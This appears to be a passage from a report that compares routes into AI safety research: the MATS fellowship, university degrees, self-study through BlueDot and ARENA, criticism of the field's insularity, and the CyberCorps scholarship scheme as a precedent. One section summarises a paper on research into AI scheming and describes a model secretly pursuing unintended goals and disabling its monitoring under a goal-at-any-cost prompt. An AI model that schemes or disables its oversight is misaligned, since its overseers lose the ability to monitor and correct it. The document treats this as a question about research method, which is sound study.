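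Having a higher degree does not clearly predict how well fellows do. *C2* tested whether information from the application, including education level, predicted mentors' ratings in three cohorts, and found no single strong predictor in all three. A moderate effect of education could have gone unnoticed, because the samples contained only 55 to 67 fellows each and the text gives no separate result for education. The ratings are also crude. Mentors were supposed to judge research execution, subject knowledge, knowledge of AI safety and commitment separately, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were recording a general impression.

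*C3* used much the same information to predict which fellows would publish. Given a pair of fellows, only one of whom had published, its model picked out the one who had about three times in four. *C3* tested the model on the same fellows used to build it, so it would do worse on new ones. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's previous publications. Education level, also in the model, contributed less. This fits what employers told MATS, that they value good work above credentials.

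These analyses cover only people MATS admitted, so they don't show that degrees are useless. Suppose that MATS admits anyone whose education and research record together reach a certain standard. An applicant with a PhD might get in with an ordinary record, while someone with a bachelor's degree would need an outstanding one. The two might perform equally well as fellows, even if the first had learned a great deal from the PhD. To find out what a PhD contributes, MATS would also have to look at applicants it rejected.

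MATS applicants also need some tangible research output in practice, according to Nathan Labenz's introduction to an interview with Kidd in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Labenz donates to MATS, which also sponsors his podcast, but this remark does not flatter a programme that wants to find overlooked people. A student with a good dissertation already has some research to show, while someone with a full-time job and no supervisor has to produce it in the evenings.

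### What a university could copy

Research managers are the easiest part of MATS for a university to copy. A department could hire one or two people to meet safety students every week, notice when a project has stalled and help with conference deadlines. They would not need to be leading researchers, and each would free some of the professors' time. MATS fellows found their research managers more useful during the 2024 extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved by then. Doctoral students are in a similar position, since they may go weeks without seeing their supervisor.

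Fellows also value their peers. In the 2024 survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. The gap is small, and people who enjoyed the company may have been more likely to reply. Still, the results support the shared training at King's and York more than a PhD in a department where nobody else works on safety.

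A university could also try applicants out as MATS does, by paying them to spend 12 weeks on a research project. It could then offer doctoral places to those who did well. Supervisors would learn much more from this than from an application form, and students could find out whether they liked research before committing to it for years. International students might need visas for a short stay, and the university would have to pay people who never became its students. Even so, this would cost little compared with a doctorate that somebody abandons in the second year.

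Close supervision is harder to copy, particularly for a taught master's. MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows. A doctoral centre can come fairly close, since UKRI asked for 20 to 40 possible supervisors for about 50 students. Cambridge's master's admits about 65 people a year, so providing a mentor for every one or two of them would require dozens of safety researchers. Most MATS mentors keep their jobs elsewhere, and a university could invite outside supervisors on the same terms, as the Valencia programme did with its teachers. But only a limited number of people can do this, and many already mentor for MATS.

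A university cannot fully copy MATS's freedom to replace its mentors. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS decided that interpretability took up too much of its research and planned to support more work on governance. It could make that change by choosing different mentors for the next cohort. King's and Imperial could not have replaced their logicians so easily. For winter 2026, MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants. In the interview with Labenz, Kidd compares MATS to an index fund because it supports many research agendas instead of betting on one. A university could gain part of this flexibility by funding some supervisors for only a year or two at a time.

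Universities can support an idea for longer than MATS can. A fellow with a difficult theoretical question may have nothing to show after 12 weeks, when reviewers decide whether to extend the fellowship. MATS says that it places people in safety jobs mainly as iterators, who run experiments and learn from the results. It also thinks that strong connectors, who develop new research agendas, make up a smaller share of each cohort than before, though their number has probably grown along with the programme. A PhD gives a connector several years to pursue ideas that may turn out to be wrong.

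### Does MATS replace degrees or depend on them?

For now, MATS depends on university degrees. It teaches people to do safety research, but most of them have already spent years studying mathematics, computing or social science at university, and MATS could not replace that education in 12 weeks. It depends much less on degrees in AI safety, because hardly any existed when most of its alumni were students.

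Yet MATS's guide to getting in suggests completing a master's or PhD in AI safety as one way to gain research experience. This support for dedicated programmes is notable because MATS competes with them. But the advice depends on finding a strong supervisor, and the guide also suggests joining a part-time research programme or doing an independent project, either of which would cost much less.

Some fellows also return to universities afterwards. Four of the 18 people in the 2024 follow-up were pursuing a PhD, but some may have started before they joined MATS, so the data don't show how many did so because of the fellowship. In the other direction, one alumnus in the 2024 survey planned to pause a PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic. Another said that more people at their university had become interested in alignment, and that their adviser was about to teach a course on safety.

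MATS therefore competes much more strongly with a taught master's in AI safety than with a bachelor's degree or a PhD. Someone who could get a place at MATS would usually be unwise to pay for a master's instead, unless they needed the qualification or the visa. But MATS accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, and a master's with a good supervised project might help some of the others get in later.

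A university could let its doctoral students spend 12 weeks at MATS as part of the degree, as York already does with placements at its partners. It would agree in advance that they would return to their supervisors. Students would get a mentor from a company or non-profit without giving up their funding, and the university would not have to recruit that mentor.

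## Self-directed study and independent research

People who apply to MATS need some research to show, and many produce it without enrolling in a degree or a fellowship. They take free courses, work through published exercises, and support themselves with a job, savings or a small grant. Because this route costs students so little, a dedicated degree has to offer something they cannot easily get on their own.

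### One path, step by step

Suppose a software engineer with a full-time job wants to try AI safety research. She might start with the free 30-hour online course described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, taking it over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, she reads and writes for two to three hours, then discusses the material with about eight other students and an expert in a two-hour video call. She needs to know roughly how developers train a language model, which BlueDot teaches in a separate two-hour course.

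She would finish with an overview of the field but very little practice. She could get that from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a five-week programming course in London that also publishes resources for people who cannot get a place. After an optional week on neural networks, students spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then a final week on their own project. They build a small language model, program agents that learn by trial and error, and design tests for dangerous capabilities.

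ARENA reports that the 26 people who finished its course in June 2026 estimated that the four weeks of taught material would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn alone. The previous cohort estimated 9.4 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the 9.6-week estimate means our engineer should expect to spend about 384 hours on the material. She might well need longer, because ARENA picked those students from 571 applicants, partly for their skill in Python.

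Next she needs a project. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers 25 hours of guided work. Students might extend a published paper or improve research software, and they publish a blog post at the end. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR and fixed bugs in a program that interpretability researchers use.

She could also post her results on LessWrong, where safety researchers may comment quickly, or share them as a preprint, a paper released before formal review. A preprint may be better if she wants a PhD place. Transformer reports that Krueger has warned that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to think its users are overconfident beginners.

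A self-taught researcher who has some work to show can apply to a fellowship or ask for money to continue. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants programme offers up to $20,000 for research, living costs or computing. The form takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average.

| Step | Hours | Price | What she needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course | 30 | Free | A basic idea of how language models learn |
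| ARENA's material, studied alone | About 384 | Free, apart from any computing she rents | Good Python |
| BlueDot's project sprint | 25 | Free | Comfortable coding and some knowledge of safety |
| Small grant application | 0.25 | Free | A plan and some evidence that she can carry it out |

The total is about 440 hours, close to the workload of the Valencia diploma in AI evaluation. At ten hours a week, she would finish in 44 weeks without leaving her job.

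### What the courses know about their results

BlueDot Impact's best career figures are for the alignment course it ran in 2022. According to its *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, 450 people applied and 342 received offers. The course cost BlueDot roughly £440 per student. Only 18 of the 342 worked on AI safety when they were accepted. About two years later, BlueDot counted 123 (36%) working on it more or less full time.

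Of the 105 new entrants, 20 had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. It doesn't claim credit for all 105. The course cost about £150,000, so if all 20 changed direction because of it, BlueDot spent about £7,500 on each. That is much less than the £34,850 in fees for one British student at Oxford, although many of the 20 presumably needed further training that somebody else paid for.

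BlueDot made this count itself, from a survey and signs of safety work in people's online profiles. The period it covers includes the release of ChatGPT, when interest in AI safety grew quickly, so some of the 20 might have changed their minds anyway. BlueDot could have checked this by looking up the 108 applicants who did not receive an offer.

The 2022 result is probably a poor guide for somebody starting now. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people and that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. Even 999 would be less than 10% of those trained. Many of the 10,000 finished recently, and some studied biosecurity or governance, but a new student still shouldn't expect a one-in-three chance of a safety job.

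Many students do not finish. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. Only 17% had submitted one in the February 2023 course. BlueDot rated 56% of the June 2024 projects as high quality, so 28% of participants produced a high-quality project. The current technical course is shorter and leaves the project to a separate course, so more people may complete it.

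At ARENA, by contrast, 26 of the 27 people who started in May 2026 finished. They were a selected group who studied full time in the same office with teaching assistants. One told ARENA that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than learning it faster. If that is typical, a person working through the exercises at home is more likely to give up than to find them too hard.

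ARENA students' ratings of their own ability rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. The students felt more confident, but nobody tested whether their skills had improved. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test, so it could fairly easily set another at the end of the programme.

Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs arranged, but all had received their offers before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those opportunities came from attending ARENA. ARENA says earlier alumni have gone to MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute, but does not say how many.

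### Cheap, quick and up to date

Self-directed students can start this month, an advantage for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. A master's student who applies to Imperial this autumn will not graduate until 2028. The engineer in the example could find out within six weeks that she dislikes the subject, after 30 hours of study and without spending any money.

ARENA's material is also recent. It added a chapter on alignment science and new exercises on AI control and interpretability between its January and May 2026 cohorts. One student then asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability because companies' priorities were changing.

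This route does not require a degree, but most people who get far along it seem to have one. All 26 people in ARENA's May cohort held or were working towards a degree: twelve a PhD, eight a master's and six a bachelor's. Most had used the course to redirect an education they already had.

Some people cannot take this route even when prices are low. Few people with small children can spend five weeks in London. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who cannot leave their work, studies or families. BlueDot cannot send grants to some countries, including China and India, so many people can study for free but cannot then get a BlueDot grant for research.

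### Researchers without graduate degrees

Some of the field's best-known researchers have no graduate degree. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has no bachelor's degree either. He left university, began machine learning research on his own and later got an internship at Google Brain. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has only an undergraduate degree. BlueDot Impact lists him among its alumni. Daniel Ziegler left a PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job.

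These careers prove that a graduate degree is not strictly necessary, but they are weak evidence of an average learner's chances, because nobody has counted the people who gave up. Ten prominent researchers who took this route would represent a 20% success rate if 50 people had tried it, but only 0.2% if 5,000 had.

They were not average learners either. Ziegler had already won a place at Stanford, and Olah's internship gave him experienced colleagues, which someone studying alone lacks. Both also entered the field when very few people worked on AI safety, whereas a self-taught applicant in 2026 competes with more than 2,000 people finishing fellowships.

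### What is hard to learn alone

Gleave's case for a PhD is that it gives students years of advice from experienced researchers, and self-directed students get very little of that. BlueDot's project sprint includes a weekly hour-long call with an expert, but about nine people share it, so each gets less than seven minutes if the expert divides the time equally.

Jones thought that students on the 2024 course had improved at telling good research ideas from bad ones, but mostly from "poor" to "okay". That's respectable for a part-time course but well short of what employers want from a research lead.

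Money is another problem. The Rapid Grants that BlueDot Impact had awarded by 2026 averaged about $3,200, enough for about a month in London. Its *Career Transition Grants* offers between $20,000 and $200,000, along with regular advice, to people who want to work on their transition full time. The first 84 of these grants averaged about $63,000. But the grant lasts for a fixed period and is not a salary, and anyone who finds a full-time job has to return what is left. Doctoral students usually have funding for at least three years.

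Self-taught researchers can also miss basic habits of experimental work, such as comparing a result with a simple baseline. Suppose the engineer trains a simple detector that uses a language model's internal values to predict whether the model's answers are honest. She tests it on 100 answers, and it is right about 90 of them. But 88% of the answers in her data are honest, so her detector is only slightly better than a program that always predicts "honest".

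She also needs a confidence interval, a range of accuracies that are reasonably compatible with her result. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* answers, an approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 90% accuracy on 100 answers, the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. It includes 88%, so she has no good evidence that the detector works. If she had tested 2,500 answers and again got 90%, the interval would be about 88.8% to 91.2%, and she could claim a small improvement. Even then, she should repeat the training with different random seeds.

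An intelligent person can learn this in an afternoon, but someone has to point out that it matters. A supervisor or reviewer would probably do so before publication, whereas a forum post can go online without either. Even ARENA, where nearly half the students had doctoral training, received requests for clearer guidance on baselines and statistical significance. Any university with a statistics department could provide that guidance without offering a degree in AI safety.

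### The charge of insularity

A whole field's habits are harder to correct than one person's mistakes. Transformer argues that AI safety researchers avoided the slowness of universities by building their own system for training, funding and publishing, and that this system has made the field insular.

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, including grants to non-profits, universities and individuals. Many of the people it supports live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. A researcher in this position may hesitate to say that a popular research agenda is a waste of money, and may rarely meet anyone who thinks so.

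Informal hiring makes this worse. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This is understandable, but it means that a route without formal credentials can favour people with contacts. A student in Nairobi with no degree and no contacts may find that route harder to enter than a PhD programme.

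Researchers who learn mainly from one community can also miss older work. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for this research misguided and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. He may be wrong about the research's value, but researchers would have trouble finding out in a field with few independent funders.

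A 2025 paper, quoted by Transformer, compares research on AI scheming with research on ape language fifty years earlier. Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper warns that a small, close community that already expects dangerous AI may be too ready to see scheming in ambiguous behaviour. It argues that the risk is serious and therefore deserves careful experiments.

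In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to combine signs into something like sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim for this purpose, studied recordings of their sessions and found that Nim was often copying or responding to signs his teachers had just made. The teachers, who hoped to see language, had produced much of it themselves. In the same way, a researcher who tells a model to achieve its goal at any cost, and then sees it disable its monitoring, may have prompted the scheming herself. She would need to run the test without that instruction before concluding much about the model's own tendencies.

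However, this precedent does not reflect well on universities. Terrace worked at Columbia, and other leading ape-language researchers also held university posts and published in scientific journals, but peer review did not prevent the mistake. Terrace corrected it by reviewing his own recordings and looking for a more ordinary explanation. Universities did at least give him the freedom to publish a result that embarrassed him and his field.

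### How much would peer review help?

Defenders of the field reply that it publishes in ordinary academic venues more than its critics suggest. A commenter on the Transformer article claimed, without giving figures, that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. In MATS's own 2024 survey, however, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. The claim may be truer of recent fellows. LASR Labs, another fellowship, says that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. This figure is self-reported and covers only one cohort, but outside reviewers made the decisions.

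Peer review in machine learning also has serious faults. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and so many academics have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, another major conference, extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice. Even fast conferences take months, so academics share preprints too, and most people have seen the important papers online before the conference. Researchers are often choosing between two informal systems, and the comments on a good forum post may be more useful than three careless reviews.

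Still, a conference can send a paper to a reviewer who does not share the researcher's assumptions, whereas forum readers mostly chose to be there. Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at conferences: they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. The first reason is more worrying than the second, which a university could easily fix.

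Another reader of the article thought most of its criticism was a few years out of date, because safety programmes no longer recruit mainly among people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. BlueDot's figures support this, since Jones reports that it was already paying for LinkedIn advertisements in 2024, at about £228 for each accepted applicant. ARENA, by contrast, deliberately advertises in "relatively narrow channels", such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, to find people who already know something about AI safety. BlueDot also tells grant applicants that they have a better chance if they took its courses or belong to the existing community. There are good practical reasons for both choices, but they keep the community small.

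Public trust is another argument for involving universities. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which a large majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. A professor who tells legislators that a model is dangerous may benefit from some of that confidence, whereas a self-taught researcher probably would not. But the survey asked about scientists in general, and if universities backed weak research, they might lose some of the public's trust without improving the research.

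### Would a dedicated degree cure insularity?

A degree could easily reproduce the same community. Coefficient Giving, under its present or former name, has paid for the Berkeley centre, every place on the Valencia diploma and most of MATS's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a further grant of £817,200 to ARENA. Coefficient Giving also paid for a master's degree for Alexandra Souly, a Microsoft engineer who decided to change career after taking a BlueDot course. The teachers overlap as well. Nanda spoke on Oxford's five-day course and to ARENA's January 2026 cohort.

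The teaching may still be good, and some subjects may have nobody else to invite. But a student who moved from BlueDot to such a degree and then to MATS could spend three years at three institutions and encounter mostly the same ideas. Academics respond to funding too. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was attractive because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

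The British doctoral centres are more independent because they are publicly funded and most of their supervisors built their careers elsewhere. York's students can learn from lawyers and health economists who have no ties to the alignment community. But these centres also do less alignment research, and only about a quarter of the projects at King's and Imperial came close to it. So far, the programmes most likely to offer fresh criticism have done the least work on alignment ideas, which need that criticism most.

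A university could do better by deliberately pairing an alignment researcher with a supervisor from statistics or psychology, and by having students defend their work before an examiner with no connection to the funder. Someone who studies animal minds would be an excellent choice for a thesis on scheming.

Independent researchers could get some of the same scrutiny without a degree. A donor who gives someone $63,000 to work alone could add $1,000 to pay two outside specialists to criticise the results before publication.

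## Cybersecurity degrees as a precedent

Like AI safety researchers, cybersecurity practitioners try to prevent harm from a technology that changes quickly, and many of them learned the work without taking a degree in it. The American government has encouraged universities to teach cybersecurity for more than 25 years, so there is a record of the results.

The comparison with AI safety is original to this report and is only an analogy. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has considered a related comparison, for AI education in general. According to its *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report*, NSF was studying with other agencies whether the American system for recognising cybersecurity programmes was "translatable to AI".

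### Recognising university programmes

In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) could not find enough people trained in information assurance, as cybersecurity was then called. According to the NSA, no textbooks covered the subject and universities struggled to develop a curriculum. In May 1999, the agency began to designate universities as centres of academic excellence if their teaching met its standards. CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History* records seven designations by that month, so these universities presumably taught the subject already.

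The Department of Homeland Security became a co-sponsor in 2004. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later counted 365 designated institutions, and CAE Community now reports more than 400. They include two-year colleges and research universities. Separate designations cover cyber defence, cyber operations and research.

This history weakens the objection that AI safety is too pre-paradigmatic to teach, because cybersecurity also lacked textbooks when the government began setting standards for it. However, the NSA employed many security specialists and knew what it wanted them to do. No AI safety employer has that kind of authority over the field, and the ones MATS interviewed expected their needs to change within two years.

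The growth in designations is also weak evidence of better teaching. Designated universities can compete for certain grants and apply to join the government's scholarship scheme, so universities have a financial reason to want the title. Some probably improved their courses to get it, and others may have mostly reorganised what they already taught. An outside body that checks the curriculum and staff should catch the worst cases of this relabelling.

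### Scholarships in return for government service

The scholarship scheme, CyberCorps, pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, students must work in a government cybersecurity job, or an approved equivalent, for as long as they held the scholarship. They have 18 months after graduating to start. Anyone who does not complete the service must repay the money, normally as a loan.

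NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) traces the scholarship scheme's growth from 31 students in autumn 2001 to a total of 6,146 by October 2025. The scheme now operates at 106 institutions. Between 2018 and 2025, about 55% of its graduates earned a master's degree, 40% a bachelor's and 3.5% a doctorate.

Its budget was about $63 million in the 2024 financial year and $72 million in 2025. Between 970 and 1,318 students held a scholarship at some point in each year from 2018 to 2025. Dividing $72 million by those numbers gives roughly $55,000 to $74,000 per student, close to the yearly cost of a doctoral student at York or a Future of Life Institute fellow. A full year's support would cost somewhat more, since some students held the scholarship for only part of the year.

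CyberCorps students need a coherent programme with a specific focus on cybersecurity, but their degree does not need that title. They come from more than 69 areas of study, and computer science is the most common major. A government that wanted more AI safety researchers could similarly pay for a computer science degree with several safety courses and a supervised project.

NSF reports that 95.3% of graduates found a qualifying job. This figure leaves out 410 people who had graduated within the previous 18 months and were still looking. The two calculations are:

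published rate = 4,724 ÷ 4,959 = 95.3%

rate including those still looking = 4,724 ÷ (4,959 + 410) = 88.0%

The yearly rows in NSF's table do not add up to its totals, but using the rows instead gives almost the same adjusted rate, about 89%. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable when most of them will soon find work. About 81% of graduates whose first job began between 2015 and October 2025 had started it within six months of graduating. Leaving out recent graduates is much less reasonable during a hiring freeze.

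Even if the 95% rate were accurate, it would be weak evidence of the programme's effect. The scholars had promised to take government jobs and faced a large debt if they did not, and some would have worked for the government anyway. In a government evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above other employees in similar posts. But universities choose the scholars by competition, so some of that difference is probably a selection effect.

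The obligation seems to bring in people who stay. In a 2024 survey of 440 graduates who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, just over half had stayed in their first post for more than three years, longer than the scholarship can require. Graduates who left government may have been less likely to reply. Still, a similar scheme could suit AI governance, where employers want people who have seen from the inside how agencies work.

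CyberCorps has done much less to produce teachers. Its rules allow up to 10% of scholars to meet their obligation by teaching cybersecurity at a participating institution. Out of 4,724 placements, NSF lists 16 graduates who took university teaching posts and four others described as educators. In its 2023 report, NSF called the shortage of qualified cybersecurity faculty a significant challenge. The academics who run CyberCorps at their universities told CSET that they wanted a structure that allowed for more PhD candidates.

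This is a serious warning for AI safety, which is already short of mentors. A scholarship scheme that mainly funded master's students and was judged by how quickly they found jobs would probably make that shortage worse.

### When the government stopped hiring

In 2025, hiring freezes disrupted the scheme's placements and left many recruits with debts, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Some scholars lost jobs or internships that agencies had already offered them, according to the news site CyberScoop, and students who could not find qualifying work could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars.

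The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had planned to take about 100 CyberCorps interns in summer 2026, but it withdrew the places during a lapse in its department's funding. Government Executive's *CyberCorps summer internships canceled by cybersecurity agency amid DHS funding lapse* (2026) reports that this added to students' uncertainty about meeting the terms of their award. CyberScoop found from the agency's emails that it had disrupted some applicants' plans for the second year running.

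The job market showed small signs of weakness before the freezes. Between the job fairs of January 2024 and January 2025, student attendance rose from 835 to 946 while agency representatives fell from 426 to 338, so the ratio went from about two students per representative to nearly three. NSF also stopped enrolling new scholars in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.

This happened even though the government was short of security staff. In 2025, an official at the Department of Defense said it needed more than 20,000 additional cybersecurity professionals, according to IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance*. About 42% of all CyberCorps placements have been in that department. A government can need thousands of people and still be unable to hire the ones it has paid to train. This matters for arguments that base the case for AI safety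 degrees on the importance of the problem, because a need for researchers does not guarantee that there will be money to employ them.

In July 2026, the department opened a 12-month apprenticeship for people without the usual qualifications. Its chief information officer said the programme "bypasses traditional academic gatekeeping" in favour of aptitude and practical ability. *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (Graham, 2026) reports high demand, although the apprenticeship pays only $22,584 a year. The American government still wanted a route into cybersecurity that did not require a degree, more than two decades after it began paying for cybersecurity degrees.

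### Should a young field set professional standards?

Governments can go further than funding courses and recognise an occupation as a profession by setting formal standards for entry, such as certificates or licences. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) considered whether the United States should do this for cybersecurity. Its committee advised against treating the whole field as one profession, but thought particular occupations within the field might be ready for professional recognition later.

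The committee accepted that cybersecurity jobs require specialised knowledge and intensive training. But it thought the technology, threats and defences were changing too quickly for rigid standards. A standard might be out of date by the time everyone had agreed on it, or discourage people from learning anything it did not cover. It would also keep some capable people out while employers were short of staff. And the field was too varied for a single standard, since it included many roles and was not solely technical.

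The committee also warned that a credential can create false certainty about who is suited to a job. The programming test MATS gave its applicants is a mild example, since it barely predicted mentors' ratings. A national certificate in AI safety could cause the same problem across the whole field, and would be harder to drop.

The National Research Council proposed two conditions for professionalising an occupation. First, the occupation should have stable skills and responsibilities, clear boundaries, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards. Second, there should be credible evidence of a problem that professional status could help fix, such as poor skills or a lack of accountability. The benefits should also outweigh the drawbacks.

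Alignment research fails the first condition, since its researchers disagree about which problems matter and AI agents can already do some of the work of junior staff. Safety assurance comes closer to meeting it, because engineers have written safety cases for decades and regulators need to know whom to trust. If a professional qualification in AI safety is warranted soon, people who approve AI systems for use in hospitals probably need it more than researchers who study deception in language models.

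None of this rules out a degree. A student can take a master's in AI safety without anyone requiring it for employment, and the committee suggested that encouraging a qualification might be wiser than requiring it. But a voluntary qualification can become compulsory in practice if enough employers ask for it.

### Degrees, certificates and experience

Many cybersecurity employers require entry-level recruits to hold certificates that hardly any beginner could have earned. ISC2 (2025), a membership body that sells cybersecurity certificates, surveyed 929 hiring managers in Canada, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States in December 2024. About a third said they required entry-level recruits to hold its advanced certificate, CISSP, which requires five years of paid experience. Another 38% said they required CISA, a different certificate that also takes five years' experience to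 earn.

In the same survey, 90% of the managers would consider someone whose only qualification was previous IT work, and 89% would consider someone with only an entry-level certificate. ISC2 concludes that experience and certificates can often outweigh a degree alone.

The detailed figures support that conclusion only weakly. Of the managers, 47% rated certificates as critical in a candidate, 44% IT experience and 43% relevant education. Even if the sample were random, each figure could be off by about three percentage points. ISC2 also has an obvious interest in certificates ranking first.

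A 2026 survey of 2,000 American employers in all fields was more favourable to degrees. Gallup conducted it with the Lumina Foundation, which promotes education after high school, so its sponsor leans towards degrees. Security Management's *Despite Training and Skill Gaps, U.S. Employers Still Prefer College Graduates* reports that employers still valued higher education but thought recent graduates needed significant further training.

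Neither survey shows whether a cybersecurity degree is worth more than one in computer science. ISC2 put degrees in IT, computer science and cybersecurity into a single category, and Gallup's employers were not specifically hiring for security. After 25 years of dedicated programmes, this is a surprisingly poor basis for advising students which to choose. The most useful finding may be that 84% of the managers ISC2 surveyed said their organisations tested applicants' skills. Employers who test applicants have less need to rely on the name of a degree, and AI safety employers seem to take the same view.

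### What AI safety could borrow

The biggest difference between the two fields is the number of jobs. CyberCorps has produced a little over 220 graduates a year on average, which is tiny compared with the Department of Defense's shortage alone. That many AI safety graduates a year would equal more than two-fifths of the research vacancies in the field on the 80,000 Hours job board.

Cybersecurity also has large public employers and a government framework that describes common roles and the skills they need. AI safety researchers work mostly for companies, non-profits and universities. The British government's AI Security Institute advertised about 70 posts a year on the same job board, and only about half needed research skills. A British version of CyberCorps could therefore support perhaps ten or twenty researchers a year, unless it counted work at universities and non-profits as public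 service.

Such a scheme should not leave students in debt because a government changed its hiring plans. It could cancel the obligation after a year of genuine job applications, or let graduates meet it by teaching. Even then, a service obligation might deter some strong candidates, as the Future of Life Institute's condition on its fellows' later pay probably does.

Designation would be easier to copy than the scholarships. A public body could publish a standard for good AI safety programmes, including how many active safety researchers should supervise students, and recognise departments that met it. This would cost far less than opening new degrees and would help applicants judge unfamiliar ones. The body should start with narrow subjects such as AI security or evaluation, where it is easier to agree on what a graduate should be able to do. To cover AI safety as a whole, it would first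 have to decide what the field includes.

American agencies have already begun to support training in the security part of AI safety. Towson University in Maryland used CyberCorps money to bring together academics and officials to write standards for two programmes of study, one on using AI to defend computer systems and the other on securing AI systems. Twelve lead authors from nine institutions finished the standards in September 2024. According to CAE Community, universities that already hold a designation in cyber defence or operations can now apply for one in "Cyber AI".

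NSF has also extended the scholarships to AI and renamed the scheme CyberAICorps. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026) lists 14 universities that won the first grants in July. Their students will learn to use AI for tasks such as detecting attacks, and to build AI systems that can withstand them. This could help meet AI companies' demand for information security skills.

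Academics from UC Santa Barbara, Georgia Tech and the University of Washington received CyberCorps funding to develop six courses on AI and security, including one called AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications. Lecturers can teach each course over ten weeks or in a shorter form. A university could add the alignment course to an existing cybersecurity degree instead of opening a new programme, and its students would still graduate with a degree that many more employers recognise than one in AI safety.
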